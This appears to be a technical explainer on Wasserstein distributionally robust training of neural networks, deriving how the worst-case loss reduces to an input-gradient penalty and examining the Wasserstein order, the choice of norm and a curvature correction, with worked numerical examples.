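# Wasserstein distributionally robust training of neural networks and its approximation by an input-gradient penalty

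## Worst-case loss when the data distribution can shift

Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation trains statistical models, including neural networks, to work on data somewhat different from their training data. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on a fixed set of examples, while the robust version minimises the average loss on the worst dataset near the training set, where "near" depends on how far the examples would have to move. Finding that worst dataset exactly is infeasible for most deep networks. For small movements, however, the worst-case loss is approximately the ordinary loss plus a penalty on how sharply the loss responds to changes in the input, and this penalty can be computed directly.

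### What the average loss leaves out

Write ℓ(θ; x, y) for the loss of a model with parameters θ on an input x with label y, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the label. With n training examples, ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation) minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ).

The average training loss depends only on the loss at the n training points. A network can make this average close to zero even if the loss rises steeply a short distance from every one of those points. This matters whenever the inputs the network receives in use differ from the training inputs. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, list the usual causes of such differences: a change in the mix of inputs, a move to a related but different domain, and deliberate attack.

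In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network in the ordinary way on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and it classified 99.2% of the test digits correctly. They then attacked it by shifting each pixel by 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction raised the loss, and accuracy fell to 6.4%. A shift of that size is visible but usually leaves the digit legible.

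Defences have since narrowed the gap without closing it. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares published robust classifiers with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs, the robust models classify 50–84% of unaltered images correctly, and 26–64% when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 4/255. The ordinary reference model reaches 93.58% on unaltered images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports a robust vision transformer with 88 million parameters whose accuracy drops from 79.1% to 53.1% under an attack of the same size.

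### Input gradient, curvature and dual norm

Suppose a model with one weight w predicts wx, and its loss is (wx − y)². With w = 3, x = 1 and y = 2, the loss is 1. The weight gradient, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to w, is 2x(wx − y) = 2. The input gradient g, which is the derivative with respect to x, is 2w(wx − y) = 6. Training uses the weight gradient to change the model so that the loss falls. The input gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes when the input changes and the weights stay fixed. For an image, g has one entry per pixel. An attacker changes the input in the direction of g to raise the loss. The training procedure of Sinha and colleagues uses both gradients. It first moves each example to raise the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss at the new position.

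Moving the input in this example from 1 to 1.1 raises the loss from 1 to 1.69. The input gradient alone gives an estimate of 1 + 6 × 0.1 = 1.6. The missing 0.09 comes from curvature, which is measured by the input Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. Here H is the single number 2w² = 18, and ½ × 18 × 0.1² is exactly 0.09.

A smoothness constant L is a bound on how fast the input gradient can change:

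‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

In the example, L = 18. In general, wherever H exists, its eigenvalues are at most L in absolute value. Many networks have no finite L. The common ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so its slope jumps at zero, and the network's input gradient can jump there too. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend smoother units.

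The dual norm is needed when distance in input space is not Euclidean. The dual norm of g is the most that a linear function with slope g can rise over a step of length one. Suppose g = (3, 4). The Euclidean norm is its own dual, so the largest rise over a step of Euclidean length one is 5, the Euclidean norm of g. If length is instead the largest change in any coordinate, as in most attacks on images, the largest rise is 3 + 4 = 7, the sum of the absolute entries of g.

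### Distance between datasets

The standard picture of Wasserstein distance, which Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use in their survey of the field, is a job of moving sand. A training set of n examples is n piles, each holding 1/n of the sand and each sitting at the location of its example. A second distribution is another arrangement of the same total amount. A transport plan lists how much sand goes from each origin to each destination, and it may split a pile. If moving a unit of sand over a distance d costs dᵖ, the Wasserstein distance of order p between distributions P and Q is the p-th root of the cost of the cheapest plan:

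W_p(P, Q) = min over plans of ( E[ d(z, z′)ᵖ ] )^(1/p),

where z is the origin of a randomly chosen grain and z′ its destination.

An example with two training inputs, far apart and each with half the probability mass, shows what a budget in this distance allows. Let p = 2 and the budget be 1, so the mean squared distance moved is at most 1. Suppose the loss is linear around each input, with slope 1 at the first and slope 7 at the second.

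| Move of first input | Move of second input | Mean squared move | Rise in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 1 | 4.95 |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 1 | 5.00 |

All three rows use the same budget. Dividing it evenly is the worst choice for an adversary, and putting all of it on the steep input is much better. The best split also gives a little to the flat input, because the first small movement there uses almost none of the budget when the budget is measured in squared distance.

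### The min-max problem

The Wasserstein ball of radius ρ is the set of all distributions within distance ρ of the training data, which the formula below writes as Pₙ. Balls that only reweight the existing examples never put mass on a new input, whereas a Wasserstein ball contains datasets made entirely of inputs that nobody collected. Robust training solves

min over θ of max over Q with W_p(Q, Pₙ) ≤ ρ of E_Q[ ℓ(θ; x, y) ].

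The trainer solves the outer minimisation, and an imagined adversary who knows the model solves the inner maximisation by rearranging the data within the radius ρ. When ρ = 0, the adversary cannot move the data, and the problem reduces to ordinary training. This is the constrained form of the problem because the radius is fixed.

This set-up also has a statistical motivation, apart from defending against attacks. The training sample only approximates the distribution that produced it. If that true distribution lies inside the ball, the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the true expected loss. *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training* (Staib and Jegelka) gives this as a reason to expect good performance on unseen data, since the sample approaches the true distribution as the sample size n grows. The argument is sound, but it requires a radius large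 enough for the ball to contain the true distribution. For inputs with thousands of coordinates, that radius is probably large, and may well be larger than any for which a small-radius approximation is accurate.

### The order p as a threat model

The order p determines how unevenly the adversary can distribute its changes across inputs. If only one of n inputs moves, it can travel up to n^(1/p) times ρ, which is 100ρ for 10,000 inputs and p = 2. As p grows, this maximum distance shrinks towards ρ because higher powers give long moves more weight. Kuhn and colleagues describe the limit p = ∞, where only the longest move counts, regardless of how much mass moves that far.

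So at p = ∞ every input has the same limit and there is nothing to share. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, state the result as a formula. With ε for the common limit and labels fixed, the worst case over the ball becomes

(1/n) Σᵢ max over x′ with ‖x′ − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; x′, yᵢ).

Ordinary adversarial training defends against the pointwise attack, which can move each input by at most ε. In the version Mądry and colleagues describe, the trainer moves every input in a batch by several gradient steps that increase the loss, keeping each one within that limit, and then updates the weights on the moved inputs.

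An adversary with p = 2 is at least as strong as a pointwise adversary with the same radius. Staib and Jegelka prove this for every order p. If no input moves more than ε, then the p-th root of the mean p-th power of the moves cannot exceed ε either, so any pointwise attack lies inside the Wasserstein ball. The extra strength comes from sharing the allowed movement unevenly across inputs, as Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) explain for classifiers in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*. An image that the network already gets wrong needs no push, and an image near the boundary between two classes needs only a slight one to change the network's answer, so the attacker can save the rest of the movement for images further from the boundary.

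Accuracy under attack depends heavily on the order p of the Wasserstein distance. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, attacked one network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, at a radius of 8/255, measuring distance by the largest change in any pixel. The network classifies 84.59% of test images correctly without an attack. Under the strongest attacks they found, accuracy fell to 55.54% at p = ∞ (the pointwise attack), 25.19% at p = 2 and 12.89% at p = 1. A better attack could lower these figures further. A radius of 8/255 is therefore much harder to withstand at order 2 than in a pointwise attack, and a table that lists both results in one column should note the difference.

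The appropriate Wasserstein order depends on the kind of shift one is worried about. Someone who submits a single doctored image gains nothing from unused budget on other people's images, so the pointwise limit fits. A shared budget seems closer to drift in a population, where a few inputs change a lot and most hardly change. However, it also allows some images to be replaced entirely, which is not a small perturbation. In the set-up of Le and colleagues, no two images are more than 1 apart, and 10,000 test images at order 2 have a total squared budget of about 9.8, so an adversary could replace nine of them with any other images.

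Intermediate Wasserstein orders fall in between. Staib and Jegelka trained MNIST networks with p = 2, 3, 4 and 7 and an overall budget of 0.1, and recorded how far the adversary moved each example. These distances clustered more tightly around 0.1 as p increased.

### Why labels stay fixed

The distance d has to cover labels as well as inputs, since a data point is a pair. The usual choice for classification is

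d((x, y), (x′, y′)) = ‖x − x′‖ if y = y′, and infinity otherwise.

The adversary then cannot change labels under any finite budget. Without this rule, it could leave a photograph of a cat untouched, relabel it "dog" and cause a large loss unrelated to how the network responds to changed inputs. Gao and colleagues add that the rule suits tasks such as ImageNet, where the labels are correct. The rule does assume that there are no labelling errors. For linear classifiers, the worst-case loss under this rule exactly equals the ordinary loss plus a norm penalty, but they note that this equality fails when the labels are also uncertain.

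Sinha and colleagues point out that an infinite cost can also confine the adversary to one small region of an image. For regression, where labels are numbers that might be slightly off, Bai and colleagues suggest a different distance.

### Origins, and why the exact problem is hard

The parts of this idea predate deep learning. Kuhn and colleagues trace it to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock to order when the seller knows only the mean and variance of demand. In 1973 Soyster proposed robust optimisation, which drops probabilities and guards against the worst value in a set. Peter Huber, one of the statisticians then working on estimates that are robust to outliers, coined the term "distributional robustness". Pflug and Wozabal were the first to define the set of distributions by transport cost, in a 2007 study of investment portfolios. Then Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, in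 *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015), centred this set, a Wasserstein ball, on the observed data and showed that for certain losses the worst case equals the value of a finite convex program, which standard software can solve. Blanchet and Murthy, and separately Gao and Kleywegt, extended the theory to far more general settings. Work on neural networks followed in 2017 from Sinha and colleagues, Staib and Jegelka, and Gao and colleagues. Gao and colleagues connected the ball to a gradient penalty.

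Neural networks lack the structure that the 2015 result relies on. The ball is an infinite-dimensional set, so searching it directly is infeasible, as *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025) notes in an application to finance. A duality formula reduces the problem to a separate search around each training input. But a deep network's loss has many peaks over its inputs, and Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the highest one is NP-hard for networks with ReLU units, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Training would also have to repeat the search each time the weights change.

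The difficulty may be less severe in practice than in theory. Mądry and colleagues restarted gradient ascent from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that it reached peaks that were far apart but nearly equal in height. This is good evidence that the search usually does well, although, as they acknowledge, it does not rule out an isolated higher peak. Each search also requires several extra passes through the network. If the loss is nearly linear over the distances in question, no search is necessary, because the input gradient alone determines the best move for each input.

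## How the worst case turns into a squared gradient penalty

Three steps turn the worst case over a Wasserstein ball into a formula in the input gradients. First, duality replaces the radius ρ with a multiplier λ that penalizes movement, so the search for the worst case splits into a separate search for each training input. Second, a linear expansion of the loss gives each search a closed-form solution. Third, λ is matched to ρ, which removes the square from the gradient penalty that results when λ stays fixed.

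### Step 1: replace the radius with a price

For order 2, strong duality is the equality

max over Q with W₂(Q, Pₙ) ≤ ρ of E_Q[ ℓ(θ; x, y) ]
= min over λ ≥ 0 of { λρ² + (1/n) Σᵢ sup over δ of [ ℓ(θ; xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) − λ‖δ‖² ] }.

Here δ is the displacement of one input, and "sup" is the supremum, which equals the maximum whenever a maximum exists. The left side limits the adversary's mean squared movement. The right side replaces this limit with a penalty of λ per unit of squared distance, so the adversary can move inputs any distance.

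The right-hand side is at least as large as the left. For any λ ≥ 0 and any distribution Q in the ball, the training data can be moved onto Q with a mean squared distance of at most ρ². Subtracting λ times that mean squared distance from the expected loss under Q and adding λρ² therefore cannot lower the result. Removing the limit on distance cannot lower the adversary's maximum either.

Without the radius constraint, the problem separates into n independent problems. In the sand picture, the adversary's score is an average over grains. Each grain contributes the loss at its destination minus λ times the squared distance it travelled, and its destination doesn't affect any other grain's contribution. The best plan therefore sends every grain to the best destination for its own starting point, so the search over all distributions becomes one search over δ for each training input. Under the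 radius constraint, moving one input farther left less room to move the others. Now λ penalizes each input's squared distance separately, at the same rate. Kuhn and colleagues call this exchange of search and average the interchangeability principle.

The harder half of the proof is showing that some multiplier λ makes the upper bound equal to the worst-case loss. Write v(b) for the worst-case loss when the squared budget is b = ρ². Mixing two distributions half and half gives the average of their expected losses and uses at most the average of their squared budgets. So v is concave, meaning that each extra unit of squared budget raises the worst-case loss by no more than the unit before. Every λ gives a straight line that lies on or above this curve, and a concave curve is the lower envelope of such lines. The λ that attains the minimum is the slope of v at b = ρ², which is the extra worst-case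 loss per unit of extra squared budget.

The proof assumes a positive radius, an average training loss that is not minus infinity, and a loss that is upper semicontinuous (its value at a point is never below the values it approaches nearby). It does not require the loss to be convex in the input, so it applies to neural networks.

The mixing argument works only because a transport plan may split the probability mass at a single input. Suppose there is one training input, and the loss is 0 at any distance below 1 from it and 1 from there on. With ρ = 0.5, moving all the mass by 0.5 leaves the loss at 0. Moving a quarter of the mass by 1 raises the average loss to 0.25, and the mean squared distance is 0.25, exactly the ρ² allowed. The dual formula gives the same value, since it equals 0.25 + 0 at λ = 1 and no other λ gives less. An adversary that had to move each input as a whole could not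 reach this loss, so the equality would fail.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn proved the equality for order 1 and a finite sample, as did Zhao and Guan. Blanchet and Murthy's *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (2016) and Gao and Kleywegt's *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) proved the general theorem, which covers other transport costs and starting distributions that need not be finite samples. Blanchet and Murthy used an abstract duality theorem from functional analysis, and Gao and Kleywegt gave a constructive argument. The concavity argument above follows a shorter, more recent proof, which Kuhn and colleagues credit to Zhang, Yang and Gao.

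With λ fixed in advance, λρ² is a constant that does not affect the weights. Dropping it leaves the penalised form, which Sinha and colleagues use for training.

### Step 2: expand the loss to first order

Write gᵢ for the input gradient at the i-th example, and replace the loss at the moved input with its linear expansion, ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + gᵢ·δ. This drops the curvature, which matters less the shorter the moves are. Each search now maximises gᵢ·δ − λ‖δ‖², and completing the square solves it:

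gᵢ·δ − λ‖δ‖² = ‖gᵢ‖²/(4λ) − λ‖δ − gᵢ/(2λ)‖².

Only the last term depends on δ. It can never help the adversary, and it vanishes at δ = gᵢ/(2λ). The best move therefore points along the input gradient and has length ‖gᵢ‖/(2λ), and the gain is ‖gᵢ‖²/(4λ). Averaging over the training set gives

penalised worst case ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + G²/(4λ),

where G is the root-mean-square norm of the input gradient. This is the squared gradient penalty, with coefficient 1/(4λ).

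Moving input i raises its linearised loss by ‖gᵢ‖²/(2λ). Subtracting the transport cost removes half of that increase, and the penalty is the average of what remains. Anyone who checks the formula by evaluating a network on the moved inputs should therefore expect the average loss to rise by about twice the penalty.

### Step 3: fit the price to the radius

For a fixed radius, duality still requires the minimum over λ. After the linear expansion, the part that depends on λ is

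λρ² + G²/(4λ).

The first term grows with λ and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative ρ² − G²/(4λ²) to zero gives λ = G/(2ρ). At that price both terms equal ρG/2, so

constrained worst case ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + ρG.

This is the root-mean-square gradient penalty, and it has no square. (The proof in Kuhn and colleagues prints the minimising price with a factor p where the algebra gives 1/p. At order 2 the printed version would be 2G/ρ. Their final formula for the penalty is correct.)

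Putting λ = G/(2ρ) into the best move gives δᵢ = ρgᵢ/G. The mean squared length of these moves is ρ², so the adversary uses its whole budget, and it moves each input a distance proportional to the steepness of the loss there. The two-input example in the previous section had slopes 1 and 7 and a budget of 1, so G = 5. The formula then gives moves of 0.2 and 1.4 and a rise of 5, matching the best split in that table.

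Suppose three inputs have gradient norms 1, 2 and 2, and let ρ = 0.1. The mean squared norm is (1 + 4 + 4)/3 = 3, so G ≈ 1.732. The penalty is ρG ≈ 0.173, and the multiplier is λ = 1.732/0.2 ≈ 8.66.

| Gradient norm | Length of move | Squared length | Rise in linearised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.0033 | 0.058 |
| 2 | 0.115 | 0.0133 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 0.115 | 0.0133 | 0.231 |
| Mean | | 0.0100 | 0.173 |

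The mean squared length of the moves is 0.01, which equals ρ², and the mean rise in loss equals the penalty ρG. Moving every input by 0.1 would use the same budget but raise the loss by only 0.167. At λ = 8.66, the squared penalty G²/(4λ) is about 0.087, half of ρG. The other half is λρ², which the penalised form leaves out.

### The square comes from the transport cost

None of the three steps uses a second derivative of the loss, so the squared gradient is not a second-order correction for curvature. If the loss is linear in the input, its Hessian is zero, and the penalised worst case still equals the ordinary loss plus G²/(4λ).

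The power of the gradient depends on the power of the distance in the transport cost. If the penalty for moving an input by δ is λ‖δ‖³ instead of λ‖δ‖², the adversary's best move has length √(‖g‖/(3λ)) and the gain is (2/3)‖g‖^(3/2)/√(3λ), so the gradient enters with power 1.5. In general, a transport cost with power p > 1 gives a gain with power q = p/(p − 1). The two powers are equal only at p = 2, which probably makes them easier to confuse.

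Under a quadratic cost, an input with twice the gradient moves twice as far and gains twice as much per unit of distance, so its total gain is four times as large. In the constrained form, where the radius is fixed, doubling all gradients only doubles the penalty. Doubling the loss doubles every gradient, and it also doubles the expected loss under every distribution and hence the worst case over the ball. A squared penalty with a fixed coefficient would quadruple instead.

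If the trainer multiplies the training loss by a constant, for instance by changing the units of a regression target, ρG keeps its strength relative to the loss, but the squared penalty does so only if the trainer also divides λ by that constant.

### Fixed price against fixed radius

The two penalties are nevertheless closely related. Write c for the coefficient of the squared penalty. The gradients of the two penalties with respect to the weights θ are

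∇(ρG) = (ρ/(2G)) ∇(G²) and ∇(cG²) = c ∇(G²).

The gradients of the penalties ρG and cG² with respect to the weights agree when c = ρ/(2G), which is the same condition as λ = G/(2ρ). So every stationary point with G > 0 of the training problem with penalty ρG is also a stationary point of the problem with penalty cG², if c is computed from G at that point. Conversely, a stationary point of the problem with penalty cG² is also stationary for the problem with radius ρ = 2cG. Since the final G is unknown before training, neither coefficient can be converted into the other in advance.

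For minima, the correspondence between stationary points holds in only one direction. Any minimum of the objective with ρG is also a minimum of the objective with the matching cG², because ρG is a concave function of G² and so lies below its tangent line, which has slope c. The converse can fail. If the lowest achievable average loss, as a function of G, is slightly concave around some point, that point may be a minimum for the squared penalty but a maximum along the same curve for the unsquared one.

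The penalties also differ near G = 0. Suppose, for example, that the lowest average loss a model can achieve at a given G is ½(2 − G)². Minimising ½(2 − G)² + ρG gives G = 2 − ρ until G reaches zero at ρ = 2, and G stays at zero for larger radii. Minimising ½(2 − G)² + cG² gives G = 2/(1 + 2c), which never reaches zero. At ρ = 0.5 the first formula gives G = 1.5, and the second gives the same value with the matching coefficient c = 0.5/3 = 1/6.

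The larger difference appears during training. When λ is fixed, the adversary's moves have root-mean-square length G/(2λ). This length is the implied radius, the ρ that the squared penalty protects against at that point in training. As training flattens the loss, G falls and the implied radius shrinks in proportion, so the adversary weakens.

In the three-input example, suppose training halves all the gradient norms, so that G drops from 1.732 to 0.866:

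| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Price fixed at 8.66: implied radius | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| Price fixed at 8.66: squared penalty | 0.087 | 0.022 |
| Radius fixed at 0.1: matching price | 8.66 | 4.33 |
| Radius fixed at 0.1: penalty ρG | 0.173 | 0.087 |

As the loss flattens during training, keeping the radius fixed requires a smaller Lagrange multiplier. If the multiplier is fixed instead, the implied radius 2cG shrinks, here to half its initial value by the end of training. This may be acceptable, since a trainer may want less regularisation once the network is smooth. But two networks trained with the same squared coefficient c can end up with quite different implied radii, and comparing them at "equal regularisation" is then misleading. Reporting 2cG at the end of training would fix that. To hold the radius constant, the trainer can use the penalty ρG, or reset c to ρ/(2G) as training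 proceeds and treat it as a constant when computing each weight update.

The squared penalty is convenient because it is a plain average over examples. Under ρG, how strongly one example's gradient is penalized depends on how steep the loss is at all the other examples.

### Other orders and other norms

The same three steps work for any order p > 1 and any norm on the inputs. The adversary pays λ‖δ‖ᵖ, and the dual norm ‖g‖_* takes the place of the Euclidean norm of the gradient. With 1/p + 1/q = 1, the first-order penalty is

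ρ × ( (1/n) Σᵢ ‖gᵢ‖_*^q )^(1/q).

Gao and colleagues call this average the empirical q-norm of the gradient. Kuhn and colleagues show in their proof that the lengths of the best moves are proportional to ‖gᵢ‖_*^(q−1). At p = 2, the lengths are proportional to the gradient norm. As p grows, q − 1 falls towards zero and the lengths become equal. As p approaches 1, nearly all of the budget goes to the inputs with the largest gradient norms.

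The table shows the two extremes and the order-2 case. Its last two columns use Euclidean gradient norms of 1, 2 and 2, with ρ = 0.1. A subscript 1 denotes the sum of the absolute values of the entries.

| Order p | q | Penalty, Euclidean distance | Penalty, distance = largest change in any coordinate | Value in the example | Moves in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∞ | ρ × largest ‖gᵢ‖ | ρ × largest ‖gᵢ‖₁ | 0.200 | 0, 0.15, 0.15 |
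| 2 | 2 | ρ × root-mean-square of ‖gᵢ‖ | ρ × root-mean-square of ‖gᵢ‖₁ | 0.173 | 0.058, 0.115, 0.115 |
| ∞ | 1 | ρ × mean of ‖gᵢ‖ | ρ × mean of ‖gᵢ‖₁ | 0.167 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |

At order 1 the moves are not unique, because any division of the budget between the two steep inputs gives the same rise. As p rises, the adversary weakens and the penalty falls. Gao and colleagues point out that deep-learning researchers had already used such penalties as heuristics, the order-∞ version in adversarial training and the order-2 version to train generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images.

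The three values are close here only because the gradient norms are close. If 99 of 100 inputs have gradient norm 0.1 and one has norm 10, the mean norm is 0.199, the root-mean-square norm is 1.005 and the largest is 10, so the choice of p changes the penalty by a factor of up to about 50. A classifier that is confidently right about nearly all of its training data can have gradient norms like these, because the usual loss is almost flat where the answer is confident and correct. At order 2, the adversary uses 99% of its squared budget on the one steep input and moves it by 9.95ρ. The approximation holds only if the loss is close to linear over that distance, not just over ρ.

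The choice of norm can matter just as much. If a gradient has 784 equal entries, one for each pixel of an MNIST digit, its sum of absolute entries is 28 times its Euclidean norm. A radius that suits one distance therefore shouldn't be assumed to suit the other. The norm also changes the adversary's best direction. When distance is measured by the largest change in any coordinate, the adversary shifts every coordinate by the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry.

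In the order-1 row, the penalty can miss part of the worst case however small the radius is. Suppose the adversary moves a fraction m of the probability mass a distance D, to a place where the loss is higher by A. The constraint requires mDᵖ ≤ ρᵖ, so m can be at most (ρ/D)ᵖ and the gain at most A(ρ/D)ᵖ. At order 2 this gain is proportional to ρ², so it becomes negligible beside ρG as ρ shrinks. At order 1 it is Aρ/D, which shrinks in proportion to ρ, as the penalty does. An order-1 adversary can therefore gain from a high loss far from all the data, and the gradients at the training inputs contain no information about that loss.

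The order-1 worst case therefore depends on how steep the loss can be anywhere. Kuhn and colleagues bound it by the ordinary loss plus ρ times the loss's Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of a change in loss to the distance moved. The bound is exact for convex losses on an unbounded input space, but computing the constant is NP-hard for general losses. Gao and colleagues recover the largest training gradient as the penalty, but only in the limit of unlimited data from a distribution with a continuous density, because a large enough sample then includes points close to wherever the loss is steepest. With a finite set of images, the order-1 entry in the table is better read as a lower estimate.

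### Choosing the average directly

In all of these formulas the order p determines how the gradients are averaged, and every training input counts equally before that. Fonseca and Junca (2025), in *Scenario-based Regularization*, propose to choose both directly. The user picks m inputs ζⱼ, called scenarios, with weights rⱼ that sum to 1, and adds the penalty

ε × ( Σⱼ rⱼ ‖∇F(ζⱼ)‖_*² )^(1/2),

where ∇F(ζⱼ) is the input gradient of the loss at scenario j and ε sets the strength. If the scenarios are all the training inputs with equal weights, this is the order-2 penalty with ε as the radius. A smaller representative subset makes it cheaper. Scenarios from outside the training set, such as days of a past financial crisis, aim the penalty at conditions that worry the user. Fonseca and Junca also test a version with a plain weighted mean of the norms, as at p = ∞.

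A theorem connects the method to Wasserstein robustness by showing that the ordinary loss plus the penalty equals a worst case over distributions of the loss value itself, within a ball whose radius depends on the model. This equality holds for any non-negative penalty, provided that the loss varies continuously and has no upper limit, so it gives no particular reason to penalise gradients. The first-order expansion is still the better justification.

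The experiments concern inventory and investment decisions, not neural networks. In the inventory problem, a shop buys five products before it knows the demand. Order-1 robustness doesn't help the shop choose quantities, because the Lipschitz constant, and therefore the penalty, is the same whatever it buys. Order-2 robustness leads to an NP-hard problem.

The scenario penalty is more manageable, although it still requires integer variables. This is consistent with Kuhn and colleagues' remark that gradient penalties can make a convex problem non-convex, which the exact worst case never does. The drawback matters little for neural networks, whose training problem is already non-convex. Across 200 simulated samples of 50 observations, the scenario penalty usually lowered both the expected cost and the gap between the average cost and the cost in the worst 5% of cases, compared with ordinary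 training. However, Fonseca and Junca chose the best ε for each sample by its performance on the test distribution, which makes the method look better than it would in practice.

The investment problem spreads money over 23 large American stocks. In one test, the scenarios were the 26 days in 2020 on which the S&P 500 fell by more than 2%. The training data came from 2021 and the test data from 2022. The best scenario portfolio had about the same expected cost as the best order-2 Wasserstein portfolio and a smaller gap to the worst cases. The version with a plain mean did somewhat better still.

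A second test used scenarios from 2006, a calm year with no daily fall beyond 2%, with 2007 data for training and data from the 2008 crash for testing. This time, order-2 Wasserstein robustness did better on both measures. Using a mean or a root mean square gave practically identical results, so that choice mattered far less than the poor choice of scenarios.

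## The curvature term and the meaning of second order

The squared gradient penalty G²/(4λ) looks like a second-order term, but "second order" can describe three different things here: a penalty that is quadratic in the input gradient, a transport cost that is quadratic in the distance moved, or an expansion of the loss that keeps the input Hessian H. The squared gradient penalty is second order only in the first two senses, because its derivation uses no Hessian. (Random noise added to the inputs leads to yet another expansion, whose leading term already contains the Hessian.)

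The Hessian H of the loss enters at order 1/λ², one order after the gradient g. The adversary's best perturbation δ has length ‖g‖/(2λ), so it shrinks like 1/λ as λ, the multiplier on the transport cost, grows. The linear gain in loss also shrinks like 1/λ, and so does the transport cost λ‖δ‖², because one factor of λ cancels. The curvature term ½δᵀHδ has no factor of λ in front, so it shrinks like 1/λ².

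### Keeping the Hessian

With a quadratic expansion of the loss in place of the linear one, the adversary maximises

gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ − λ‖δ‖².

Setting the derivative to zero gives (2λI − H)δ = g, where I is the identity matrix. The best move is therefore (2λI − H)⁻¹g, and the gain is

½ gᵀ(2λI − H)⁻¹g.

The gain is finite only if 2λ exceeds the largest eigenvalue of H, or equals it and the gradient has no component along the corresponding eigenvectors. Otherwise the loss curves upwards in some direction at least as fast as the transport cost, and the adversary gains without limit by moving further. The gradient penalty, G²/(4λ), does not reflect this condition, since it is finite for every positive λ. A network's loss is not really quadratic, so an infinite value means only that the best move is no longer short.

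Along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue h, the effective price of movement is 2λ − h instead of 2λ. Upward curvature makes movement cheaper for the adversary, and downward curvature makes it dearer. When λ is large compared with all the eigenvalues, the gain expands as

‖g‖²/(4λ) + gᵀHg/(8λ²) + gᵀH²g/(16λ³) + …

The leading term is the squared gradient penalty, and the next is the curvature correction. The 1/λ³ term is correct only for a quadratic loss, because the third derivatives of a general loss also contribute at that order.

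### The expansion at a fixed radius

For a fixed radius ρ, write C for the mean of gᵢᵀHᵢgᵢ over the training data. Duality now requires the minimum over λ of

λρ² + G²/(4λ) + C/(8λ²).

Without the last term the minimiser is λ = G/(2ρ). The last term moves it to about G/(2ρ) + C/(2G²), but a function is flat near its minimum, so this shift changes the value only at order ρ³. Substituting λ = G/(2ρ) gives

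constrained worst case = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + ρG + (ρ²/2)·C/G² + o(ρ²),

where o(ρ²) stands for an error that becomes negligible beside ρ² as ρ shrinks. García Trillos and García Trillos (2021), in *On the regularized risk of distributionally robust learning over deep neural networks*, reach the same curvature term by a shorter route: they take the moves ρgᵢ/G that are best for the linear problem and insert them into the quadratic expansion. They offer this as a motivation and do not prove it.

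The ratio κ = C/G² is a weighted average over the inputs of the loss's curvature along its own gradient, gᵢᵀHᵢgᵢ/‖gᵢ‖², with weights ‖gᵢ‖². The adversary divides its squared budget among the inputs in the same proportions. An input with a small gradient therefore contributes little, even if the loss curves sharply there, and curvature at right angles to the gradient contributes nothing. In the pointwise case, p = ∞, the adversary moves every input equally far, and the formula of García Trillos and García Trillos uses an unweighted average of these curvatures.

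ρG understates the worst case when κ is positive, because the loss gets steeper as the adversary moves along the gradient, and overstates it when κ is negative, because the loss levels off. The curvature term is ρκ/(2G) times the gradient penalty, so its magnitude stays below a tenth of the penalty as long as ρ is below 0.2G/|κ|. This is a more useful test of "small radius" than ρ alone.

For a ReLU classifier with cross-entropy loss, κ cannot be negative. The network's outputs are linear in the input between kinks, and cross-entropy is convex in those outputs, so H has no negative eigenvalue wherever it exists. But H does not capture the changes in slope at the kinks, where the slope can increase or decrease abruptly.

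Adding the curvature term to the training objective, as some methods that penalise curvature do in other forms, carries a risk with smooth units, where κ can be negative. The truncated expansion can then fall below the ordinary loss, which the true worst case never does, so training could lower the objective by bending the loss sharply downwards at the training inputs. There is also little evidence that the term helps. García Trillos and García Trillos trained a small convolutional network on MNIST for five epochs, measuring distance by the largest change in any pixel. Accuracy under attack was 0.7% after ordinary training, 23.11% with the gradient penalty and 22.94% with the curvature term as well. The curvature term raised training time from 1.13 to 1.38 times the baseline.

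### When the gradients are small

The expansion divides by G², so it requires G to be large compared with the radius. Suppose the only training input has gradient (0.1, 0) and a Hessian that is zero along the first coordinate and 8 along the second. The curvature along the gradient is zero, so at ρ = 0.1 the expansion predicts that the loss rises by ρG = 0.01. But the adversary's best move is 0.0125 along the gradient and about 0.099 along the second coordinate, which raises the loss by 0.0406.

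The adversary's best strategy changes at ρ = 0.0125. Below that radius, the adversary moves only along the gradient, and the expansion is exact for this quadratic loss. Above it, the corresponding multiplier λ = G/(2ρ) is small enough that 2λ is less than the eigenvalue 8, so the adversary does better by also moving perpendicular to the gradient.

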